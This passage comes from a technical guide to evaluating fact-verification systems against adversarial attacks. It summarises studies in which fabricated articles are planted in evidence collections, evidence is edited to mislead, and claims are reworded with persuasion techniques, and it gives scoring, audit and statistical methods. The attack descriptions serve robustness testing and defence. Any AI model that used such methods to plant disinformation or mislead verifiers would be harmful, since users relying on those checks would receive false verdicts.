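Adding a false passage and leaving the true ones in place usually gives a clearer test than replacing them all, because the verifier still has the evidence it needs to reach the original verdict. Du, Bosselut and Manning tested both in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022). They generated 10 articles per claim by giving the claim as a headline to Grover, a language model that writes news articles. They then gave three FEVER verifiers genuine evidence, a mixture of genuine and fabricated evidence, or fabricated evidence alone. The table gives the verifiers' accuracy on claims whose correct label was Refuted.

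| Verifier | Genuine | Genuine and fabricated | Fabricated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 74.03% | 39.63% | 27.09% |
| KGAT | 72.50% | 42.45% | 31.47% |
| MLA | 78.71% | 71.84% | 29.76% |

MLA and KGAT looked about equally weak when given only fabricated evidence, but MLA was 29 percentage points more accurate when genuine evidence was also available. Only the mixed test shows this difference, because a verifier given only false evidence has no genuine evidence to compare it with. GPE's tests that replace all three documents have the same limitation.

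Added text can still displace genuine text, because the verifier reads only a limited amount. To check for this, Du and colleagues replaced the fabricated sentences a verifier had retrieved with random sentences from FEVER's collection. Accuracy fell by about 7%, compared with about 30% for the fabricated sentences, so most of the damage came from their content. The evaluator in the invented evaluation could similarly add neutral documents of the same length as a control.

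Claims with no genuine evidence are harder to score. On claims labelled Not Enough Information, MLA's accuracy fell from 73.13% to 31.87% when Du and colleagues added fabricated text. They conclude that verifiers are more easily misled when there is no genuine evidence to compete with the false text. But if the only relevant text in the collection confirms the claim, Supported may be a reasonable verdict. An operator who includes such claims needs an extra rule, such as not counting an unsupported statement on an unknown page as confirmation.

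The expected verdict is clearest when the inserted text is irrelevant to the claim. Du and colleagues also changed the names, numbers or other key words in a claim and inserted the resulting sentence into a relevant article. For a claim about the year of Damon Albarn's debut album, one inserted sentence gave the year of "Stefan Blur's" debut instead. That sentence is not evidence about Albarn, yet sentences like it cut CorefBERT's combined accuracy on Refuted and Not Enough Information claims from 73.05% to 53.83%. The test is fair, though few real attackers would write such sentences.

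Generated evidence can also be unrealistically close to the claim. The verifiers were wrong more often on the roughly 20% of claims that Grover copied word for word. In a separate test, CorefBERT was 32.62% accurate when Du and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the claim into a relevant article, but only 4.78% accurate when they inserted the claim itself. They say Grover's copying does not change their conclusions, but it probably exaggerates the threat from attackers who write before they know how the checker will word the claim.

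In the invented evaluation, every attacker knows the claim, so the threat model allows copying it. The evaluator should still flag copies with a simple text comparison and report their results separately.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Shah's multilingual tests show why the expected verdict matters. They used 190 claims in each of four languages (English, German, Greek and Romanian), plus two sets of English translations that the language model GPT-4o-mini had made from the Greek and Romanian claims. The evidence was professional fact-checkers' articles, from which the same model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah's corruption rules included deleting sentences, altering details and replacing sentences with unrelated ones in the same language.

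Each rule was tested at severities of 40% and 70%. Misleading edits, which alter details in the sentences closest to the claim, reduced accuracy the most. At the higher severity, they cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on English claims from 80.00% to 16.84%. On German claims, accuracy fell from 70.53% to 30.53% at the lower severity and to 24.21% at the higher severity.

Shah counted only the original label, Refuted, as correct. Suppose a false claim says a bridge cost £40 million, and a fact-checking article gives the true figure of £14 million. If an edit changes the article's figure to £40 million, and nothing else in the article contradicts it, the article now supports the claim. A verifier that answers Supported has read the article correctly but is marked wrong. If an edit instead makes the article vague or contradictory, the right answer may be Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence,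 the other labels in Shah's test. The fall to 16.84% may therefore include real errors, correct readings of altered evidence, and reasonable doubts about vague or contradictory articles.

Shah does not report checking what the right verdict was after editing, or break down the wrong verdicts, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. The scoring also rewards a model for ignoring its evidence, because a model that always answered Refuted would get every false claim right at both severities.

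Scores for Llama's explanations give mixed evidence about how to interpret the fall. Shah had other language models score the explanations, partly on how well they used the evidence. One judge's average score for the English explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the more severe misleading edits. Shah concludes that automated judges underestimate the damage, but the scores would also stay fairly high if Llama were reasoning sensibly from altered evidence. However, the total includes marks for political and cultural neutrality, which hardly changed, while the marks for logic and use of evidence fell the most.

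Deleting random sentences at the milder severity cut Llama's German accuracy to 49.47%, while replacing sentences with unrelated ones cut it only to 66.84%. If Shah also chose the replaced sentences at random, both manipulations removed about the same amount of information and should have changed the correct verdict about equally often. In that case, the 17-point gap must have a cause other than changed verdicts, such as the model's response to shorter articles.

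The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Shah says that the accuracy calculation used only Refuted claims, of which English has 181. But 80.00% and 16.84% match 152 and 32 correct answers out of 190, the total number of English claims. The difference of nine claims is too small to explain a fall of 63 percentage points.

The results support Shah's warning against relying on small language models when their evidence may be corrupt, because users would have received wrong answers about false claims. The results do not show how often the models misread the evidence.

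### Weighting attacks by correctness

This problem also arose in earlier research on rewritten claims. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) describe a paraphrasing system in which 17.7% to 22.3% of the outputs were not paraphrases and 14.0% to 19.3% were ungrammatical. In their own attacks, they reworded claims but kept the original evidence, because new evidence would have needed new annotation.

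The FEVER 2.0 contest included a penalty for faulty attacks. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, explain that each attacking team could submit up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers for the three labels. The organisers checked that each claim was grammatical, had a suitable label and followed the annotation guidelines. They then scored each team's attacks by their potency:

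potency = correct rate × average of (1 − FEVER score) across the verifiers

The correct rate is the share of submitted claims that passed the check. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the verifier gave the right verdict and, if the verdict was Supported or Refuted, the right evidence. Potency therefore counts correct verdicts with the wrong evidence as errors, unlike the attack success rate. On one set of paraphrased claims, verifiers gave the right verdict 43.06% of the time but had a FEVER score of zero.

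The table compares the qualifying teams and the organisers' rule-based attack. Dividing potency by the correct rate gives the error rate before weighting. For TMLab, the result matches the figure in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

| Attacker | Correct rate | Error rate before weighting | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.71% | 79.65% | 51.54% |
| TMLab | 84.81% | 78.80% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 81.44% | 68.50% | 55.79% |
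| Rule-based attack | 82.33% | 60.34% | 49.68% |

NbAuzDrLqg had the highest error rate, but over a third of its claims failed the check, and the weighting moved it from first place to third. *DeSePtion* (2020), a paper from the CUNLP team, similarly defines a correct claim as one that is grammatical and coherent and has the correct label and evidence.

The contest also used correct rates to score the verifiers. A verifier's resilience is its average FEVER score across the attackers, weighted by each attacker's correct rate:

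resilience = sum of (correct rate × FEVER score) ÷ sum of correct rates

A failure against a careful attacker lowers a verifier's resilience score more than a failure against a careless one. Papelo had the highest resilience, 37.31%, although its FEVER score on ordinary claims was the second lowest of the eight systems.

Multiplying the error rate by the correct rate, the share of claims that pass the check, can mislead if the error rate includes faulty claims. In an earlier version of the formula, Thorne and Vlachos first removed the claims that failed the check and measured the error rate on the rest. The product is then the share of all submitted claims that were both acceptable and successful. If the faulty claims are left in, the product equals that share only when faulty and correct claims fool verifiers equally often. In practice, faulty claims can succeed much more often.

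### Checking each successful attack

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, check each successful attack individually instead of applying an average correctness rate. Their method covers only rewritten claims, so the evidence stays fixed. They used GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B to rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways, producing 4,000 rewrites. A valid rewrite had to keep the original false statement. For example, the claim "Danger UXB is a desk" is false because Danger UXB is a television series. One rewrite called it a television series, and the verifier no longer returned Refuted. This counts as a successful attack in an ordinary success rate, even though the rewrite had corrected the claim.

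The check has three steps:

1. A language model breaks the original claim into simple statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date or a negation.
2. A second model checks whether the rewrite implies each of those statements, and fixed rules compare details such as dates and quantities.
3. The rewrite passes only if it preserves every statement. It may add others.

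Cen and colleagues use the result to calculate a validity-aware attack success rate (VASR):

VASR = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (F × H)

N is the number of false claims that the verifier initially judged correctly. For each claim, F is 1 if the verdict is no longer Refuted after the rewrite, and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if the rewrite passes the check, and 0 otherwise. Only a rewrite that changes the verdict and preserves the false statement adds to the total.

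The largest gap came from rewrites by Mistral-7B that omitted or weakened details. They changed the verdict of a verifier built on the language model Gemma-7B for 294 of 375 claims, a success rate of 78.40%. Only one of the 294 rewrites passed the check, which reduced the rate to 0.27%. A filter that kept only rewrites similar to the original claim still left a success rate of 32.00%, so a similarity score is a poor substitute for checking meaning.

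The check also changed which attacker looked stronger. Against a BERT verifier, Mistral-7B's complex rewrites had a success rate of 90.03%, compared with 57.10% for GPT-4.1's. When only valid rewrites counted, Mistral-7B's rate fell to 15.11% and GPT-4.1's to 51.66%.

The check makes mistakes. Two expert annotators judged a sample of 400 rewrites, 40 from each combination of language model and type of rewrite. Of the rewrites the check passed, 80.95% were valid (its precision), and it passed 94.44% of the valid rewrites (its recall). These figures correspond to 210 passes, of which 170 were valid and 40 were not, and 10 valid rewrites that it rejected.

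About 5% of the rejected rewrites in the sample were therefore valid. If the same share of Mistral-7B's 293 rejected successes were valid, the real rate would be about 4% rather than 0.27%, which is still far below 78.40%.

These results also show why an overall correct rate is not enough. Across all 10 sets of rewrites, the Gemma-7B verifier's verdict changed for 35.2% of them. The check passed 52.5% of the sampled rewrites, and multiplying these two figures gives an estimated VASR of 18.5%. But many rewrites changed the verdict because they were invalid. The check passed only 13.6% of the rewrites that changed the verdict, so the actual VASR was 4.8%.

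A small repair test supports this explanation. Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites that had fooled the verifier but failed the check, and had GPT-4.1 restore the original false statement in each. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the verifier.

Applying this idea to evidence would require a different check, because the claim stays the same and planted evidence is meant to be false. H would have to be 1 only when the altered collection still justified the original verdict and the changes obeyed the threat model. The check would look for remaining evidence for every part of a Supported claim, or at least one remaining contradiction of a Refuted claim. It would need to search many documents and sometimes combine several of them.

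An automated check would also need a rule for conflicting sources, which a model that compares one text with another cannot supply. A model that decides whether evidence supports a claim is also a kind of verifier, so the attacks under test might fool it too. For instance, lookalike characters could make it reject an item that any human reader would accept. The check could sort the items, but people should audit its decisions.

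### An audit procedure

A program can check the limits on access and budget for every item before the test. People are needed for the right verdict and the plausibility of the text, and they can usually judge only a sample. A workable audit has five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, the evaluator writes rules for the right verdict, with examples. The rules cover missing details, conflicting sources and claims with several parts.
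2. After the test, the evaluator draws a random sample of the items that changed a correct verdict. The sample represents each attack combination in proportion to its number of changed verdicts. The evaluator mixes in other manipulated items and some untouched evidence, so that annotators cannot assume that every item contains a successful attack.
3. Two annotators work separately. They see the claim and all the relevant texts in the altered collection, with their sources and dates, and choose a verdict. They do not see the original label, the type of attack or the verifier's answer, and they may not look up the claim.
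4. The annotators say whether each text would pass as genuine on the page or site where it appears.
5. The evaluator calculates how often the annotators agreed, and a third person then settles the disagreements.

A very persuasive false passage might fool annotators who judge blind as well as the verifier, and the audit would then discard one of the most dangerous attacks as invalid. So after the annotators record their first verdict, the evaluator should tell them which texts the attacker changed. They can then look for something in the evidence that should have led a careful reader to the original verdict, such as a better source or an impossible date. If they find it, the attack is valid. The evaluator should keep both the blind verdict and the later judgement, because attacks that fool people deserve separate attention.

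When checking plausibility, asking whether a passage would look normal on a particular website is closer to the invented threat model, which requires readable text that fits its page, than asking whether a machine wrote it. For each of 1,000 claims, Du and colleagues showed three crowdworkers five pieces of evidence and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers identified only 23.6% of the machine-written pieces, and 48.6% of their selections were correct. The fabricated text was evidently hard to recognise, but it was not necessarily believable. One of the paper's examples, a passage about diabetes in India, includes the figure "-9 145 trillion".

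Agreement also needs a measure that allows for chance. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two annotators reached with the agreement expected if they had given the same proportions of answers at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cen and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.84 on whether rewrites were valid, before resolving their disagreements. Judging several conflicting documents is harder than comparing two sentences, so an evidence audit might produce a lower kappa. A low kappa usually means the rules are unclear, so the evaluator should revise them and have new annotators repeat the audit.

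### Correcting the invented result

In the invented evaluation, 1,200 of the 4,000 items change a verdict from the original label to a different one, a rate of 30%. Annotators audit 100 of these 1,200 changes and find 60 valid. The estimated number of valid successes is therefore 720, and the corrected rate is:

30% × 60% = 18%

Because the audit covers only 100 changes, the valid share of 60% has a sampling error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. That error alone could put the corrected rate between about 15% and 21%. Testing the same claim 20 times adds further uncertainty. Auditing 400 changes would narrow the range to about 17% to 19%. If each item took an annotator five minutes (an invented figure), two annotators would need about 67 hours combined, compared with 17 hours for the smaller audit.

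The annotators agree on 88 of the 100 audited changes. They both call 54 valid and 34 invalid, and split on 12, with each calling six of those valid. Chance agreement would be 52%, so kappa is 0.75. The third person decides that six of the 12 are valid. The corrected rate would have been 16.2% if all 12 had been ruled invalid and 19.8% if all had been ruled valid, so the disagreements matter less than the size of the sample.

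The average also hides a large difference between the two kinds of attack. The numbers in this table are invented too.

| | Camouflaging | Planting | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Changed verdicts | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Changes audited | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Valid | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Invalid because the right verdict changed | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Invalid because the text was implausible | 2 | 8 | 10 |
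| Rate before correction | 25% | 32% | 30% |
| Corrected rate | 6% | 23% | 18% |

Most of the camouflaging attacks appeared to work because they had removed the only evidence, which made Not Enough Information the right answer. Applying the average valid share of 60% to camouflaging would have given a success rate of 15% instead of 6%. The 6% is still a rough estimate because it rests on only 25 audited changes, and a sample of 100 is far too small to correct each of the 20 combinations separately.

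The 30 changes in which the right verdict changed represent about 360 of the 4,000 items, or 9%. The operator should still see this figure, because users would have received a verdict that was wrong about the world. A verifier that interprets the text more accurately would not prevent these errors. The operator would need to protect the encyclopedia articles, or add independent sources so that one edit cannot remove the only proof.

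The 18% is a share of all 4,000 items, including invalid ones that did not change a verdict. The evaluator must also audit some of the other 2,800 items to find the success rate among valid attacks. If 90% of those 2,800 were valid, there would be 3,240 valid attacks in total, and the 720 successes would be 22% of them.

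## Scoring the results within the attack set

After correction for invalid items, the attack succeeds in about 720 of the 4,000 tests in the invented evaluation, a rate of 18%. This average doesn't show how many of the 200 claims an attacker could make the verifier misjudge, because the 720 successes may be concentrated on a few claims or spread across all of them. It is also less precise than one would expect from 4,000 tests. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that the verifier judged all 200 claims correctly on the original evidence.

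### Average and worst case

An average gives every test equal weight. Worst-case scoring instead counts a claim as broken if at least one of the 20 attacks produces a valid wrong verdict. If all 20 attacks succeed on the same 36 of 200 claims and on no others, there are 36 × 20 = 720 successes and the worst-case rate is 18%. The same 720 successes could also be spread over every claim, with four on each of 120 claims and three on each of the other 80, which would make the worst-case rate 100%.

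The table adds two cases between these extremes and a column for an attacker who tries five of the 20 attacks at random. All the numbers are invented.

| Where the 720 successes fall | Claims broken by 1 random attack | By 5 random attacks | By all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 claims, 20 successes each | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 72 claims, 10 each | 18% | 35% | 36% |
| 120 claims, 6 each | 18% | 52% | 60% |
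| 120 claims, 4 each, and 80 claims, 3 each | 18% | 67% | 100% |

If c of the 20 attacks succeed on a claim, the chance that k randomly chosen attacks include at least one success is:

1 − C(20 − c, k) ÷ C(20, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a claim with four successes and an attacker with five tries, the chance is 1 − 4,368 ÷ 15,504, or 72%. The same formula therefore gives the average when the attacker has one try and the worst case when the attacker has 20.

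Results for each kind of attack narrow the range. Planting accounts for about 648 of the successes. Each claim faces 14 planting attacks, so those successes must involve at least 47 claims, and the worst-case rate must be at least 23.5%.

The share of claims vulnerable to at least one attack can't be below the success rate of the strongest single attack, but reporting only that attack can badly understate the model's vulnerability. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which introduces a tool for combining attacks, describes an extreme case where each attack succeeds on a different part of the test set. With 20 such attacks of equal strength, each would succeed on only 5% of claims even though every claim was vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends scoring each example against all the attacks, though it notes that the strongest single attack often comes very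 close to the worst case in practice.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares the average and worst-case scores. The average shows most clearly how a gain against one kind of attack reduces robustness to another, but the worst case is the more natural score for security because an attacker can choose the method that works best on each input.

That argument assumes the attacker can find out which method works. In the invented evaluation, the operator loads a new copy of the collection once a month, so an attacker who plants a text and waits for the verdict gets one try a month. Twenty tries would take more than a year and a half. An attacker could rehearse on a similar verifier, but a text that fools one verifier may not fool another. An attacker with no feedback would probably use whichever method usually works best, so the success rate of the best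 single combination is a better estimate of that attacker's success than the average or the worst case.

The evaluator should calculate one worst case over the 11 combinations within the realistic attacker's limits and another over all 20 for the stronger attacker, who can do everything the realistic one can. A single figure for both would include combinations that the threat model rules out for the realistic attacker.

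Worst-case scoring also needs a larger audit. A random sample of changed verdicts is enough to correct the average, but a claim counts as broken only if annotators find a valid changed verdict for that claim. They can check each claim's changed verdicts one by one and stop at the first valid one. With six changed verdicts per claim and 60% of them valid, auditing all 200 claims would take about 330 checks if the invalid ones were spread at random, and more if they clustered on certain claims.

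### A large gap in practice

The two scores were far apart in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of persuasive language. The researchers faced the same choice of score, but they attacked only the claims, so their figures don't measure evidence manipulation.

The researchers had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite each claim once with each of 23 persuasion techniques, including slogans, appeals to authority and deliberately vague wording. They told the model to keep the facts the same. An annotator then judged 690 rewrites, 30 for each technique, against the correct evidence. The researchers dropped eight techniques because 80% or fewer of their rewrites kept the original label, which left 15 versions of each claim.

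The test used 6,666 FEVER claims, half true and half false. Three verifiers received the correct evidence and had to answer True or False. The table gives their accuracy.

| Verifier | Original claims | Blind | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |

The blind condition averages over all the rewrites to represent someone who picks a technique at random and knows nothing about the verifier. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9 percentage points, compared with at most 10 for simpler changes such as synonyms and typos.

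The oracle condition uses the most damaging of the 15 versions for each claim. It represents an attacker who can submit every version to the verifier, see its confidence in each answer, and publish the version most likely to fool it. This takes only 15 queries per claim.

The success rate of the strongest technique is a poor substitute for the worst-case rate. Of the false claims that the RoBERTa verifier had correctly rejected, rewriting got 7.0% accepted on average. Vague wording, the best single technique, got 38% accepted. Choosing the best technique for each claim raised this to 75.9%, so different techniques must have worked on different claims.

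Some of that gap probably comes from faulty rewrites. In the annotated sample, 90.22% of rewrites from the 15 techniques kept their label. Most of the others had become too vague or subjective to verify, so a verifier limited to True and False cannot label them correctly. If faults occur independently across techniques, about 79% of claims have at least one faulty version among their 15. The oracle picks the most damaging version of each claim, so it may pick faulty ones unusually often. A fault rate of about 10% can therefore affect the worst-case result much more than the average.

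The oracle may also understate the danger. Leite and colleagues call it an upper bound on the attack's effectiveness, but it covers only one rewrite per technique, all written by a small model. With more rewrites, it could break more claims but never fewer. Likewise, the worst case over the 20 attacks in the invented evaluation is a lower bound on what an attacker with every option could achieve, and only a certificate can provide an upper bound.

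### How success grows with attempts

Attackers can also repeat one method with new texts. If each text has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This assumes that all claims are equally easy to attack. If each attempt on a claim has the same chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average over problems of unequal difficulty can improve much more slowly, because the hardest problems take many attempts to solve.

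*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each item its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1, with a shape set by two parameters, α and β. The expected share of items that survive N attempts is:

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

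Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. With α = 1 and β = 19, the average chance per attempt is 5% and the formula simplifies to 19 ÷ (19 + N). The table compares this case with two others that have the same average, and all three are invented.

| Attempts per claim | Every claim has a 5% chance | Chances vary (α = 1, β = 19) | 10% of claims have a 50% chance, the rest none |
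|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 10% |

An evaluator who tests one text per claim can't tell these cases apart, although the operator should respond to them differently. Every claim needs protection in the first case, whereas protecting the evidence for a tenth of the claims would solve the problem in the last.

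The evaluator has to repeat at least one combination to find out which case applies. Ten model-generated texts per claim would add 1,800 items and require only computing time and some auditing. Writing as many texts by hand, for a combination that needs one text per claim, would take about 300 hours at the invented rate of 10 minutes per text.

### Curves and separate results

A curve over attempts shows how persistent an attacker has to be. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting success against the attacker's effort and against the size of the change. It gives the example of two classifiers that both fall to zero accuracy, one after 10 steps of an attack and the other after 100. The second is harder to defeat, even though both end with the same accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also prefers curves to results at a single budget.

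A curve of average success rate against budget, drawn from the 20 combinations, can mislead because camouflaging makes up a larger share of the combinations at larger budgets. It accounts for one of the six combinations at the small budget, three of the 10 at the medium and two of the four at the large. Camouflaging has a corrected success rate of only 6%, compared with 23% for planting. Even if the budget had no effect, the average would fall from about 20% at the small budget to 18% at the medium and 15% at the large, and an operator could wrongly conclude that larger attacks do less damage.

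A fair curve keeps the goal, access, method and knowledge fixed and changes only the budget. The plan has four pairs of combinations that allow this comparison. Three compare the small and medium budgets for planting, and one compares the medium and large budgets for camouflaging. To get two curves with three points each, the evaluator could add two large-budget combinations of model-generated planting, one with add access and one with replace access. This would take 400 more items.

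The overall average has the same weakness, since it depends on how many attacks of each kind the evaluator chose. With 10 planting and 10 camouflaging combinations at the same success rates, the average would be about 15% instead of 18%, although the verifier would be no safer. The evaluator should therefore report the result for each combination beside the overall average.

### The margin of error

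The usual standard error for a success rate p over n independent tests is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it with every result and multiplying it by 1.96 to get a 95% margin of error. For a rate of 18% over 4,000 tests, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way.

The 4,000 tests aren't independent, however, because each claim appears in 20 of them. If the genuine evidence for a claim is thin, many of its 20 attacks will probably succeed, and if the evidence is strong, most will probably fail. Miller treats such groups of related tests as clusters. His formula starts from the variance for independent tests and adds a term for every pair of tests in the same cluster:

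clustered variance = independent variance + (1 ÷ n²) × sum over pairs of (score of one test − average) × (score of the other − average)

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If every claim has m tests and the scores of any two of them have correlation ρ, the result is:

clustered variance = independent variance × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 tests per claim and an invented correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 4,000 tests then carry as much information as about 381 independent ones (4,000 ÷ 10.5). The margin grows by a factor of √10.5, from about 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points, so the rate could plausibly be from 14% to 22%. The audit covered only 100 changed verdicts, and the audit's error widens the margin to almost five points.

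Corrections of this size also occur in real evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. The evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming a value. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes clustered standard errors for language model evaluations.

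The correlation also affects how to divide a fixed number of tests between claims and attacks. With a correlation of 0.5, five attacks on each of 200 claims are equivalent to 333 independent tests. Using 20 attacks per claim raises that to only 381, and no number of attacks could raise it above 400. Using five attacks on each of 800 claims also takes 4,000 tests, but these are equivalent to 1,333 independent ones and cut the margin to about 2.1 points. An evaluator who mainly wants a precise average should add claims, while one who wants to find more weaknesses may still prefer to add attacks.

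A comparison between two verifiers can be more precise if both face the same items. Some claims are hard for both, and these shared difficulties cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two verifiers' scores, and the correlation is between those scores. If each score has a margin of 3.9 points and the correlation is 0.5, the difference between the scores also has a margin of 3.9 points. Testing the verifiers on two separate sets of claims would give the difference a margin of 5.5 points.

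Results for single combinations are less precise because each rests on 200 tests. A success rate of 18% has a margin of error of about 5.3 points. Even if all 20 combinations had the same true success rate, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about seven points by chance. A small lead is therefore weak evidence that one attack is the most dangerous.

### When an attack never succeeds

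If one combination fails on all 200 claims, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that it never works. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making 200 failures in a row implausible. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which such a run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1.5%. A quicker approximation is to divide three by the number of tests.

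The same caution about clusters applies if all 20 combinations fail on every claim. Dividing three by 4,000 would give a limit below 0.1%, but this treats the 20 attacks on each claim as independent. With no successes, the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation between attacks on the same claim. It is safer to count the 200 claims and keep the limit of 1.5%.

The limit applies only to claims and attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If one language model wrote each of the 200 texts in a single attempt, the result covers further single attempts by that model on similar claims, but not a better model or an attacker who writes 50 versions and keeps the best. A zero may also reflect a weak attack or a mistake in the test software, so the evaluator should first check that the same attack can fool another verifier.

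### Estimating unseen types of failure

The evaluator may also want to know whether the attacks have revealed most of the ways in which the verifier fails. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted a method from ecology to answer a similar question about software. After catching many insects in a forest, ecologists can estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate is:

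chance of a new type = (types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of samples)

Böhme's samples were random inputs to a program that reads image files, and his species were the paths the program took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million.

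Suppose annotators in the invented evaluation confirm 400 valid failures and sort them by cause, such as preferring the newest page when dates conflict or overlooking the word "not". If 12 types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. This works because any of the 400 failures could have come last, and the last one would have been of a new type only if no other failure shared its type. That is true of 12 of the 400.

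The 3% is a share of failures, and only 18% of attacks succeed, so only about one attack in 185 would reveal a new type. The 3% estimate also depends on how finely the annotators sort the failures. It would be 100% if they gave each failure its own type and zero if they called them all "wrong verdict", so they should agree on the sorting rules before they begin.

A sample of 400 gives only a weak guarantee. According to a bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the estimate from N samples is within the following distance of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ:

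1 ÷ N + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ γ) ÷ N)

For 400 samples and 95% confidence, this is about 26 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the chance of a new type is below 29%. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of types.

Types that tend to occur together can also distort the estimate. In the software tests Lee and Böhme report in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, an estimator that allows for this had one-fifth of Good-Turing's median error. A tester relying on Good-Turing would waste seven times more time before stopping than one using the new estimator.

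Checking the estimate after every batch creates another problem, because a tester who stops as soon as it looks low may have stopped on a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester looks. In a simplified version of the method, the tester keeps a score that starts at 1. To test whether the chance of a new failure type is still at least 10%, the tester multiplies the score by 1.1 after each test that reveals no new type and by 0.1 after each test that does. If the chance is exactly 10%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. It then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a score of 20 is good evidence that the true chance is lower. If the first 32 tests reveal no new type, the score passes 20.

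New failure types are common early in testing and would push this score close to zero, so the full method averages many scores with different starting points and step sizes. Li and colleagues tried it on records of AI agents writing software, with failures sorted into 538 types. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new failure type in the next session was below 10%. A similar guarantee for a verifier could need far more than 200 claims.

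### Why a searching attacker breaks the estimate

Good-Turing assumes that the next failure will come from the same source as the earlier ones. In the invented evaluation, that source is a fixed mixture of 20 combinations. An attacker who studies the verifier's mistakes doesn't draw from this mixture. Suppose a weakness appears in one of every 10,000 texts the evaluator's methods produce. It contributes almost nothing to the 3%, but an attacker who discovers it can exploit it in every later text.

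Böhme's early results suggested that the estimates remained fairly accurate even when the testing software learned from its own discoveries, though there were exceptions. In one case, the tests were forecast to reach 71.7% of the program's code five minutes later, but they reached 83.3%. Böhme attributed the jump to the software's adaptive search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk from adaptive search. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search learns, and a tester may need to continue for orders of magnitude longer than the estimate suggests.

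*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits the Good-Turing estimate to attackers whose resources and search methods are no better than the tester's. In the invented evaluation, the estimate doesn't cover anyone who can refine a text over hundreds of attempts.

Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the test and real use if they know how much more or less often each kind of task will occur. An evaluator could do the same if they knew, for example, that planting is twice as common in reality as in the attack set. But nobody knows in advance how often a searching attacker will produce each kind of text. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" when the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily between tests, because past results then give no information about the next one.

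## Testing attacks outside the set

The 18% success rate in the invented evaluation covers only 20 attack combinations. The operator also wants to know how well the verifier handles other attacks. To test this, the evaluator can withhold some attacks from the people who build or tune the verifier, then check whether it also does well against those attacks.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a formal version of the problem. The defender prepares for a threat model S, but the real attacker has a larger one, T, which includes everything in S and more. For either threat model, the risk is:

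risk = average over all inputs of (the worst loss that any permitted manipulation causes)

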